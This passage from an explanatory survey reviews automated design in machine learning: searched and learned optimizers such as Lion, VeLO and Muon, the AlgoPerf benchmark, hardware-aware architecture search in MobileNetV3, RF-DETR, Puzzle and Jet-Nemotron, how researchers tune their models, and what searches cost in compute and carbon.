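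Success on small tasks often failed to carry over to larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline. After a program had removed the lines with no effect, the winner amounted to the following rule, where *s* is the current value of the learning-rate schedule:

*g* ← arcsin(clip(*g*, *s*))

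*m* ← 0.899*v* + 0.101*g*

*v* ← 1.109*m* − 0.109*g*

*w* ← *w* − 0.0002*s* × (*m*/√(*m*²) + 0.4602*w*)

People then simplified it. They deleted the arcsine and the clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, because results were just as good without them. The expression *m*/√(*m*²) is simply the sign of *m*, either 1 or −1. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the second and third lines together update *v* as a single running average that keeps 99% of its old value. Renaming that average *m* gives Lion:

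*c* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w* ← *w* − *η* × sign(*c*) − *ηδw*

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Lion moves every weight by exactly *η* at each step, apart from weight decay. It stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. People had already invented optimizers that use only the sign, but the search found one that computes the update from a different average than the one it stores. When Chen and colleagues used the same average for both, as a simpler sign-based rule would, a small image transformer's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

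The reported gains were large but uneven. Lion raised the accuracy of a larger image transformer from 75.5% to 77.4% with plain training, but only from 80.1% to 80.8% with strong data augmentation. It reduced the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of up to five on a huge private image collection, and by half for one language model. But on a text collection of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), Lion and the baseline, a relative of AdamW, had the same perplexity. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the baselines, and they acknowledge that Lion's advantage shrinks on very large, high-quality data sets.

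Later tests with more thorough tuning found no clear advantage for Lion in language modelling. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. It fell further behind as models grew, whereas in Chen's experiments its speedup on language tended to increase with model size. Lion's smaller memory use is a more dependable benefit than its speed.

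### VeLO, a neural network that trains other networks

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a function *U* whose own parameters *θ* come from training:

*w* ← *w* − *U*(*g*, other information; *θ*)

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built the largest early learned optimizer, *VeLO*. For each block of weights in the model, a recurrent network takes as input summaries of the weights and gradients, the current loss, and the fraction of training completed. It then sets the parameters of a small network, with four units per hidden layer, that computes the update for each weight. Because the input includes the fraction of training completed, VeLO can learn its own learning-rate schedule.

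Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO by making small random changes to *θ*, training a model to completion with each version, and shifting *θ* towards the versions that ended with lower training loss. They repeated this over a wide variety of small tasks for about four weeks, using 1,000 to 4,000 chips at a time, for a total of about 4,000 TPU-months.

Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train within an hour on one chip. They ran VeLO without any tuning, but tuned the learning rate of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, with 15 trials per task. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also usually beat NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, even when NAdamW was tuned with 1,000 trials per task. This was a strong baseline, so weak tuning is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, they had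 designed the 83 tasks to resemble those VeLO was trained on.

Results differed on harder tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) ran VeLO on four larger tasks from a public benchmark and measured how long it took to reach a fixed target. They left all the conventional optimizers at default settings. In the table, a score of 1 means the optimizer was the fastest on every task.

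| Optimizer | Speed to training target | Speed to validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |

VeLO was much slower than untuned Adam at reducing training loss, the task it was trained for. This is strong evidence against VeLO, because tuning could only have helped Adam. VeLO did better than the other optimizers on the validation targets, but this is weaker evidence, because tuning them might have reversed the result. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy and untuned NAdamW reached 71.4%, while a result from hyperparameter optimization in the same comparison reached 77.5%. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did better on validation because the other optimizers overfit by reducing training loss too far.

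They also disputed the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters, because users have to specify how many steps training will take. On one task, VeLO reached the training target in time only when the specified number was 25% too low, and on another only when it was the full number.

### DiscoRL and the design of learning rules

In reinforcement learning, a rule must specify what the program, called an agent, should learn from its rewards. People usually choose this themselves, for instance by having the agent predict the total future reward from each action. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper, that their DiscoRL system learns this part of the rule as well.

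The agents make extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A separate meta-network sets the learning rule by defining the loss that each agent minimises, based on its predictions and rewards. The meta-network begins with random parameters, so the first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents then learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and the system calculates how to change the meta-network to improve their performance. The resulting rule can train new agents. Some of the extra predictions turned out to anticipate useful events, such as large upcoming rewards.

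Oh and colleagues discovered a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. According to the *Nature* paper, it outscored every earlier rule on those games, including the one in MuZero, a leading hand-designed system. The comparison favours Disco57 because it was discovered on the same games, though people had also spent years refining their own rules on Atari. Disco57 also performed well on two collections of games that it had not seen. Oh and colleagues then added those collections to the Atari games to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods across these benchmarks, and that the rules improved as more varied environments were added.

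DiscoRL's success on unseen games is some of the better evidence for automated design. But final scores don't show how much tuning each rule received, and comparing the rules under a fixed tuning budget would be more informative.

### AlgoPerf, a contest with fixed tuning budgets

Such a contest exists for ordinary optimizers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare training methods, and proposed a benchmark called AlgoPerf. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed its first competition, which received 18 entries from ten teams. Each entry trained the same networks on identical machines, and the organisers measured how long it took to reach a validation target. The eight main tasks included image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

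The competition had two tracks. In the external-tuning track, each team supplied one search space for all tasks. The organisers drew five configurations from it, ran them all, and counted the fastest to reach the target. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median. In the self-tuning track, entries had no adjustable settings, and any tuning they did during training counted towards their time. Because this takes longer, they had three times the external track's time limit.

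Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track, training about 28% faster on average than the organisers' tuned NAdamW baseline. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients within a weight matrix vary together. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages past weights instead of following a fixed learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning track. It was about 8% faster than that track's baseline, which no other entry beat.

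People designed both winning rules. Neither Lion nor VeLO was entered in the contest, so its results can't be used to rank them against the winners, but they do show how difficult it is to meet VeLO's original goal of an optimizer that works without tuning. Such an optimizer has to cope with very different tasks, and most self-tuning entries failed to reach the target on several of them. Schedule-Free AdamW came closest to the goal. On the seven tasks that both completed, it was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, which had five machines trying different settings at once.

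The winners stood out mainly for reliability. Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and no entry reached the target on all of them. Such thorough testing is rare partly because it takes so much compute. Scoring one external-tuning entry took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or about 145 days of continuous use.

### Muon and the effect of a well-tuned baseline

The most prominent recent rival to AdamW is also a human invention. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and demonstrated it in speedruns, contests to train a small network as fast as possible, where language-model agents now also modify optimizers. *Navigating LLM Valley* gives a simplified version of the rule, which applies to a whole matrix of weights *W* with gradient *G*:

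*M* ← *βM* + *G*

*W* ← *W* − *η* × NS(*M*)

The Newton–Schulz operation, NS, makes the update about equally strong in every direction in which the matrix can act. If *M* has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, NS(*M*) has a strength of roughly 1 in each, so the strongest direction no longer dominates the weaker, rarer ones. When a language model is trained with Muon, AdamW usually updates the first and last layers.

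Muon's advocates reported that it needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and several other new optimizers came with claims of similar savings. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the validation loss, and stopped when no further change did. They used the same procedure for every optimizer, then measured how many tokens AdamW would need to match the final loss of each of the others.

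No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Those that treat weights as matrices, including Muon and Soap (a relative of Shampoo), were about 1.3 times as fast on models below 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, they were only about 1.1 times as fast, and average scores on practical language tasks did not improve. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best for shorter runs, but Soap overtook it in much longer ones.

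Poor tuning of AdamW explains much of the gap between these figures and the earlier claims. Suppose AdamW needs 20 billion tokens to reach a certain loss with an inherited learning rate, but only 10 billion with a good one. If a carefully tuned new optimizer needs 9 billion, it appears 2.2 times faster than AdamW with the inherited rate, but it is only 1.1 times faster when both are well tuned. The error is the same whether a person or a program invented the new optimizer.

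A baseline can be weak even after proper tuning. Sophia is another optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup. Its inventors searched for AdamW's best learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which can miss good combinations, as AlphaGo's developers had discovered. This may affect some optimizers more than others. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two modified versions of AdamW above Muon, contrary to Wen's results. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the other team's use of much smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, and partly to its less extensive tuning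 of learning rates.

It is also uncertain whether Muon's advantage disappears in large models. A curve that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is almost six times the size of their largest model. Developers of much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, have adopted Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Their adoption is not a controlled test, and they may have had other reasons for it. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) credits optimizers of this kind with more stable training and settings that carry over better between model sizes.

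### Different ways to make tuning equal

Which of two optimizers wins under equal budgets can depend on whether the budget is training data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image transformers. Muon won all 20 comparisons with equal amounts of training data. With equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because computing updates with the standard Muon code took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite an overhead of under 10% for efficient implementations, so better code could change the result.

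AdamW also did better with little tuning. When only one randomly chosen configuration was tried, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. Copying AdamW's settings to Muon would not solve this. In fine-tuning, where developers train a finished language model further on a narrower task, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's.

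An optimizer's lead in pretraining doesn't always survive fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW overtook those pretrained with Muon after fine-tuning. In larger models, the reversal occurred with fewer tokens per parameter.

### Smaller learned optimizers

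Learned optimizers improved considerably in 2026, partly because researchers left more of the tuning to people. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) note that VeLO failed on models above 600 million parameters despite its enormous meta-training. They trained their own optimizer, Celo2, for just 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. It learns only the direction of the update, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule. It also uses Muon's Newton–Schulz step, and AdamW for some of the weights.

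Celo2 remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it beat VeLO and AdamW and was competitive with Muon. Moudgil and colleagues generally tried seven learning rates for each optimizer except VeLO, which sets its own. The tuning was equal in one sense, but the highest rate tried was 0.001, whereas Wen and colleagues had found 0.008 best for AdamW on a model with 130 million parameters. The two teams used different training setups, so AdamW's best rate may have been lower in Moudgil and colleagues' setup, but the range could have limited AdamW's performance on the smaller language models.

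*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved Celo2, a learned optimizer, by changing how it learns to handle long training runs. In seemingly fair tests on models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, the new version beat well-tuned AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer, on every task. But Muon, another hand-designed optimizer, still reached the lowest loss on language modelling.

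Learned optimizers may also need less tuning. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train and then worked on new tasks without retraining. On one image task, AdamW was the most accurate of the tuned conventional optimizers, but finding its settings took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. A user would have to repeat such a search for each new task, but not the meta-training. However, the 0.87 GPU-hours cover only the final version, and its designers presumably trained others before it.

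## What released models and practitioners use

Benchmark contests usually reward the lowest error or the shortest training run. Developers who release a model also have to run it, often on one kind of phone or GPU, so they may prefer a network that is slightly less accurate but twice as fast. Automated search has done well at finding such networks, but in most of the released examples, people chose the main design and a program adapted it to the hardware.

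### MobileNetV3 and phone processors

Google's MobileNetV3, a pair of image networks for phones, combined automated search with hand design. The search followed the method behind MnasNet, which gave each candidate the score

accuracy × (latency / target)^−0.07

where latency is the time the candidate takes to process an image on a real phone. A network that takes twice the target time keeps 2^−0.07, or about 95%, of its score, so its accuracy has to be about 5% higher to compensate. According to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), a second program then removed underused parts over several rounds, and people made further changes. They took out an expensive layer, and they halved some sets of filters because many filters were mirror images of each other.

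*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) reports that the larger MobileNetV3 was 3.2 points more accurate on ImageNet than the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and took 20% less time to run. The smaller was 6.6 points more accurate than a MobileNetV2 of similar speed. These gains combine the effects of the search, the trimming and the manual changes. Some of the difference may also come from training, since Bender and colleagues later raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.3 points with their own training recipe. If MobileNetV3 gained nothing from that recipe, the larger network's lead would fall to about 1.9 points.

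### RF-DETR and object detection

Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) searched for detectors that run in a few milliseconds on the T4, an NVIDIA server GPU. They started from LW-DETR, a hand-designed detector, and kept its general structure. A backbone network turns patches of the image into features, and decoder layers refine a set of queries, each of which can report one object. They also chose a new backbone, DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on a huge collection of images.

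The program could change the image resolution, patch size, number of decoder layers, number of queries, and number of windows that restrict attention to nearby parts of the image. It trained one network with shared weights while varying the resolution, patch size and windows at random. It then ran a grid search over all 6,468 combinations, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. This was feasible because no combination needed its own training run.

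The smallest RF-DETR scored 48.0 average precision (AP) on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, while the smallest version of D-FINE, a hand-designed rival, scored 42.7 at similar speed. AP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and places their boxes more accurately. However, of these two models, only RF-DETR was pretrained on Objects365, a large detection data set.

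Robinson and colleagues also changed LW-DETR into the medium RF-DETR one step at a time, which gives a better idea of what the search contributed.

| Cumulative change | AP on COCO | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| LW-DETR, medium size | 52.6 | 4.4 ms |
| Gentler training settings | 51.6 | 4.4 ms |
| DINOv2 backbone | 53.6 | 4.7 ms |
| More pretraining on Objects365 | 54.3 | 4.7 ms |
| Training with varied configurations | 54.6 | 4.7 ms |
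| Configuration found by the search | 54.6 | 4.4 ms |

Most of the two-point gain came from the backbone and the pretraining, which people had chosen. Training with varied configurations added 0.3 points, which may be within the noise between runs. The search added no accuracy in this sequence, but it offset the 0.3 milliseconds that the slower backbone had added.

The larger RF-DETR models, which came from an architecture search, had no clear advantage over the hand-designed D-FINE on COCO. At the extra-large size, D-FINE scored 59.3 and RF-DETR 58.6, both in 11.5 milliseconds. A still larger RF-DETR reached 60.1 but took 17.2 milliseconds. Robinson and colleagues point out that they could take this larger model from the same search, whereas people would have to design a larger D-FINE.

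All the COCO scores come from the validation images, so RF-DETR's may be partly due to luck in choosing among thousands of configurations. RF100-VL, a collection of 100 varied data sets, has separate test images. The medium RF-DETR scored 61.7 on these and the medium D-FINE 60.6, but the smallest D-FINE was slightly ahead of the smallest RF-DETR before extra fine-tuning. Robinson's team also tried a separate search for each data set. At the three smallest sizes, this scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than reusing the configurations from COCO, but the models were slightly slower. At the large size, it scored 0.2 points lower but produced a faster model.

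### Puzzle and the rebuilding of trained language models

A large language model usually consists of many identical layers. Each has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a finished model of this kind, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to run efficiently on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU.

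People decided which replacements the program could use. Each of the 80 layers had six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, including the original, smaller versions and removal. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10^138 possible models. The team handled the parts separately to avoid training whole candidate models.

1. They trained each replacement part to imitate the output of the original part, using about a billion tokens of text. Treating attention and feed-forward parts separately meant preparing 1,200 parts instead of 4,320 combinations.
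2. They measured how long each part took on the GPU and how much memory it used.
3. They put one replacement at a time into the original model and measured how much the model's predictions changed.
4. A solver chose one combination for every layer.
5. They trained the assembled model to imitate the original, using 45 billion tokens. Meta had trained the original on over 15 trillion.

In simplified form, the solver picks an option *j* for each layer *i* to minimise

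Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), subject to Σ *t*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *T* and Σ *m*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *M*

Here *s* is the change in predictions, *t* is the running time, *m* is the memory, and *T* and *M* are the limits on time and memory. If removing attention from layer 50 changes the predictions by 0.01 and removing it from layer 30 changes them by 0.05, the solver removes it from layer 50 first, provided both removals save the same time and memory. The formula assumes that the damage from separate replacements adds up, which can't be exactly right because later layers receive altered inputs. But the solver takes only seconds, and the final training repairs some of the errors.

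The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the original's average benchmark accuracy and generated 1.76 to 2.17 times as much text per GPU, depending on input and output length. The solver left layers 16 to 42 largely intact and made heavy cuts to attention in many later layers.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing the layers at similar speed. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

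| How the program chose the layers | Final training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | none | 78.4% |
| Solver, allowed only to remove parts | none | 75.4% |
| Greedy rule, one layer at a time | none | 70.7% |
| Most parameters that fit | none | 23.1% |
| Solver | 10 billion tokens | 79.7% |
| Random choice of trained parts | 10 billion tokens | 66.0% |
| Original 70B model | not applicable | 81.7% |

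The random choice used the same trained parts and the same final training, so the 13.7-point gap is due to the selection. This gap is far larger than the gains over random choice on CIFAR-10, because many of the combinations here badly damage the model. A single random draw is still a weak baseline, and the greedy rule, which used the same scores as the solver, came closer to the solver's result.

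None of these controls was a layout an expert had designed for the same speed. The nearest comparison is with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Puzzle sped up Llama-3.1-8B until it ran slightly faster than the smaller model on a consumer GPU. The sped-up model scored 74.0 on a mixture of two benchmarks, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 70.4. But the two models were trained differently, so the gap doesn't show the effect of layout alone.

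NVIDIA was still using search in this way in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how its developers cut a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. They converted a memory limit into a target number of parameters, then trained a small router to select which parts to keep. One loss penalised the router for missing the target, and another for differences from the original model. The developers fixed some choices by hand in advance, such as how many experts (specialised subnetworks) process each token.

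### Where language models keep full attention

Full attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the model must store data about every token. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3.1-70B needs about 320 kilobytes per token, or 21 gigabytes for a text of 64,000 tokens. Linear attention replaces this data with a fixed-size summary, which saves memory and time but can lose details. Many recent models therefore mix the two, and designers or an automated search must decide which layers keep full attention.

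*Jet-Nemotron* (2025) automates the choice of attention type for each layer. It starts from a trained model with full attention in every layer and freezes the feed-forward weights so that the search can focus on attention. According to *Super Apriel* (2026), it builds a supernet with several kinds of attention in each layer and uses beam search to place them. Beam search repeatedly extends a few of the best partial arrangements and keeps only the best results. Jet-Nemotron's developers then selected a type of linear attention and designed a new block themselves.

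The resulting 2-billion-parameter model generated text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base on an H100 with a text of 64,000 tokens. It also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the two models were trained separately, so the difference in accuracy could come from data or training as well as architecture. The speed advantage comes mainly from the architecture and would be smaller on short texts, where full attention has less to store.

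*JetViT* (2026) applied a similar search to image networks and found that two full-attention blocks were enough to recover the original model's performance. Letting the search combine three types of attention instead of two reduced the number of full-attention blocks needed.

*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, searched for a design from scratch. People chose the kinds of blocks the search could combine, and the search measured latency and peak memory on the target hardware, which included ordinary processors and chips specialised for neural networks. The best design used short convolutions, which mix only neighbouring tokens, in most layers and attention in a few. Adding linear attention or state-space layers, which many human-designed hybrids include, brought no benefit within the latency and memory limits. Liquid AI released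 dense models of 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters with this layout, along with a larger model that uses 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters per token. It reports that its models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as other companies' models of similar size, but these models also differ in training.

Jet-Nemotron retains linear attention and LFM2 omits it. These choices don't necessarily conflict, because Jet-Nemotron's figures are for long texts on a data-centre GPU, while LFM2 has to respond quickly on small devices.

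Search can also help when the goal is to make the best use of a limited number of parameters rather than to increase speed. In *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), such a search found an architecture at least 1.21 points more accurate on common-sense reasoning than every 500-million-parameter baseline.

### Why search suits deployment

Expertise is a poor guide to how fast a model will run on a particular chip, but a program can time each option. An operation that needs less arithmetic may run more slowly because it leaves much of the processor idle, as happened with EfficientNet. Puzzle notes that even the connection between GPUs can change which architecture is best, and few experts could work out such effects for every machine.

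Timing requires care, however. Robinson and colleagues found that GPUs slow down when they overheat or draw too much power, and that pausing for 200 milliseconds between images made measurements much more consistent. Some earlier papers had also timed a detector at 16-bit precision but reported its accuracy at 32-bit. When Robinson's team used the D-FINE developers' code to convert that model to 16-bit, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5. Changing one export setting fixed the problem.

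A small speedup becomes valuable when many people run the same model. The search made the medium RF-DETR 0.3 milliseconds faster per image. At that rate, the time saved would equal the 10,000 GPU-hours the search used after about 120 billion images, which 1,000 cameras recording 30 frames a second would produce in about 46 days. A laboratory that trains a network once to answer a research question may never save as much computing time as the search used.

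Reusing trained weights reduces the compute needed to evaluate each candidate, and it can also make the scores more reliable. In the early weight-sharing methods, developers retrained the chosen architecture from scratch, and the ranking often changed. RF-DETR is released with the same weights that were scored during the search, so it mostly avoids this problem. Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron train the chosen model further after the search, so their rankings could still change. Because these methods start from a trained model, they also inherit the knowledge that people and computing time have put into it, so they improve on human designs more than they replace them.

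### Written rules in medical imaging

One of the most successful automatic systems for medical image segmentation, in which a program outlines organs or tumours in a scan, does very little searching. Fabian Isensee and colleagues introduced the system, nnU-Net, in 2018. It builds on the U-Net, a human-designed network from 2015, and keeps most training settings fixed. It measures properties of the data, such as the sizes of the scans and the spacing between their points. Written rules use these measurements and the GPU memory to set the image preparation, the network's depth and how much of each scan it processes at once. The system trains only a few versions and uses validation results to choose or combine them.

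Users of nnU-Net don't have to tune anything, but nearly all of its decisions come from experts who wrote down what had worked on earlier data sets. Anyone can repeat these decisions exactly, which is an advantage over ordinary manual tuning.

Many researchers later proposed other architectures and reported better results. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) compared such methods under stricter conditions and found that most did not surpass the original 2018 baseline. It attributes the earlier claims to a widespread lack of rigour in validation. Isensee also led this re-evaluation, so his team had an interest in the outcome and knew nnU-Net better than its rivals. However, the team published updated baselines that others can check.

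The result shows that a fixed set of good rules can match years of new architectures, so automated search has less to gain in this field than the published improvements had suggested. It doesn't show that written rules beat automated search, because people designed most of the competing architectures.

### What language-model reports disclose

In these examples, no search program designed a very large language model from scratch. LFM2 and Nemotron-Flash are small, while Puzzle, Jet-Nemotron and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt modify existing models. According to Bercovich and colleagues, developers give large models uniform layers mainly because such models train stably and scale easily, not because they run efficiently.

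Some developers explain their choices. According to Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, the team kept a standard architecture to keep training stable and chose the size of the largest model using rules fitted to smaller ones. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that it had tested doubling the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens within a layer, for Kimi K2. This lowered validation loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed to generate long texts by 83%, so the team kept the smaller number. In both cases people made the decision using planned experiments, and neither report describes a program that searched freely over architectures.

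Other reports give the final values with little explanation. The 2024 DeepSeek-V3 report, for example, lists the model's 61 layers and optimizer settings but mostly leaves out how the team chose them. The values could have come from experience, a small grid search or an extensive automated search. Companies may also keep their methods secret because those methods are commercially valuable, and they usually publish even less about the architecture of their leading closed models. A report's failure to mention search is therefore not evidence that the developers tuned by hand.

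### What researchers say they do

Surveys cover some of the work that technical reports leave out. In 2020 Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked researchers with papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, how they had run their experiments. Varoquaux gives response rates of 35.6% and 48.6% in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*. That would be roughly 510 and 330 papers if the survey covered every accepted paper.

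Most of the authors had tuned their models. Almost half of those who did tuned by hand, and most of the rest used grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 configurations. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports from the survey that authors tuned hyperparameters in 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers, but used something other than manual tuning, random search or grid search in only 7% and 6%.

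Varoquaux suggests that the high cost of training is the most likely reason for using such simple methods. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the preference for grids, which usually need more trials than the alternatives.

The interviews and survey by Hasebrook and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Of their 20 interviewees, 14 worked in universities and six in industry. Two avoided Bayesian optimization because they felt they didn't understand it well enough. Another two, both academics, used grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers. One researcher tuned by hand to avoid arguments with colleagues over shared machines. Another wouldn't use even a "mega highly optimized" Bayesian tool if it lacked a convenient online dashboard.

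Some reasons for manual tuning were more technical. People changing an architecture wanted to notice mistakes quickly, and one interviewee had requirements that were hard to express as a score, such as smooth model output.

Hasebrook's team then ran an online survey in which 71 people answered the questions about methods and goals, but only 31 completed the whole questionnaire. Manual tuning was the most widely used method, followed by Bayesian optimization, grid search and random search. About 15% of respondents had used only one method.

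Over 97% of the respondents wanted better model performance, but 76% also wanted to reduce their own effort and 69% wanted to understand the model better. They rated manual tuning as very helpful for understanding. Some interviewees had said that manual tuning spared them an extensive search, but respondents did not generally find that it saved computing, and they rated Bayesian optimization higher for that. Most saw no notable difference in how well the methods improved performance.

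Bayesian optimization looks much more popular in this survey than in the conference survey, but Hasebrook and colleagues asked whether people had ever used a method, while Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked about the experiments in particular papers. Hasebrook's team also recruited by email and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in tuning. Neither survey covers language-model agents, so current habits may be quite different.

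Self-reports also can't show which method works best. People may describe a mix of judgement and small grid searches as manual tuning, and they may forget trials that failed. About 75% of Hasebrook's respondents who wanted better performance said they had achieved it, but few could have known how well another method would have done with the same computing time.

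## What search costs and how tuning is carried from small models to large ones

The cost of an automated search is easy to write down:

search cost = number of trials × cost per trial

The computing a search needs can be measured in final runs, where one final run is the computing needed to train the finished model once. A search with 300 full-size trials takes 300 final runs. If each trial needs only a thousandth of a final run, because it uses a smaller model, less data or early stopping as in Hyperband, the 300 trials together take 0.3 of a final run.

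A search pays for itself if

gain per use × number of uses > search cost

If the search finds settings that reach the same quality with 10% less computing, each training run saves 0.1 of a final run, so the smaller search breaks even after three runs and the full-size search after 3,000. Savings can also come after training. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that most companies use more energy running models than training them. In their example, a model uses 10% of its energy in training and 90% in serving users. A replacement that took twice as much energy to train but 20% less to run would lower the total from 100 units to 20 + 72 = 92.

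### The bills for early architecture searches

Zoph and Le trained their 12,800 networks for 50 epochs each, running 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Zoph and colleagues, including Le, report that this took 28 days, which is consistent with the three to four weeks given in a 2019 survey by Thomas Elsken and colleagues.

At 28 days, the search on 800 GPUs used 22,400 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues give this number in GPU-hours, which understates the compute by a factor of 24. They make the same error for NASNet, whose search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. NASNet's search also ran on faster GPUs, and they estimate it was about seven times as efficient as the earlier one.

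Weight sharing reduced the compute needed for search much further. The reported search time was about half a GPU-day for ENAS and between 1.5 and 4 GPU-days for DARTS, at most a five-hundredth of NASNet's. The DARTS figures leave out about one GPU-day for choosing among the results of several searches and another 1.5 for training the final network. For these small image networks, finding an architecture now took about as much compute as training it.

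Few researchers record what it costs to develop a network by hand. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, recorded it for a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, its developers ran 123 small grid searches and 4,789 training jobs, which took 9,998 GPU-days. That is five times as many as the NASNet search took, although on slower GPUs. On rented machines, training the model once would have cost between $52 and $175, and the whole project between $103,000 and $350,000. This is only one project, but it shows that comparing the full cost of an automated search with the cost of training a single hand-designed network can be misleading.

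### The carbon cost of the Evolved Transformer

The same paper is better known for its estimate of the emissions from an automated search. In 2019 David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the standard network for translation. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel.

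They started from the 979 million training steps that So's team had reported. A large Transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight GPUs, so they calculated

979,000,000 / 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,120 hours

on an eight-GPU machine. They then multiplied by the machine's power use, an allowance for cooling and the average emissions of American electricity.

The error was in the 84-hour figure, because So's team had searched with a much smaller model as a proxy and scaled up the winners afterwards. Strubell and colleagues did use the smaller model's training time in a separate estimate for Google's TPU chips. That estimate was 32,623 hours on a single TPU core, with a rental cost of at most $146,848, compared with up to $3.2 million for the GPU version. They gave no emissions for it because they had no public figures for the chips' power use, so the larger estimate spread instead.

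Patterson's team included the developers of the Evolved Transformer, who knew how the search was run. It used 200 TPU chips for 6.8 days, consumed 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 88 times less than the estimate. They attributed a factor of 18.7 to the confusion over proxies, which made the estimate too high even for an average data centre. Google's more efficient chips and buildings account for the remaining factor of about 4.7. The team had an interest in a low figure, but it had measurements that outsiders lacked, and it conceded that the necessary details were scattered over several sections of the original paper.

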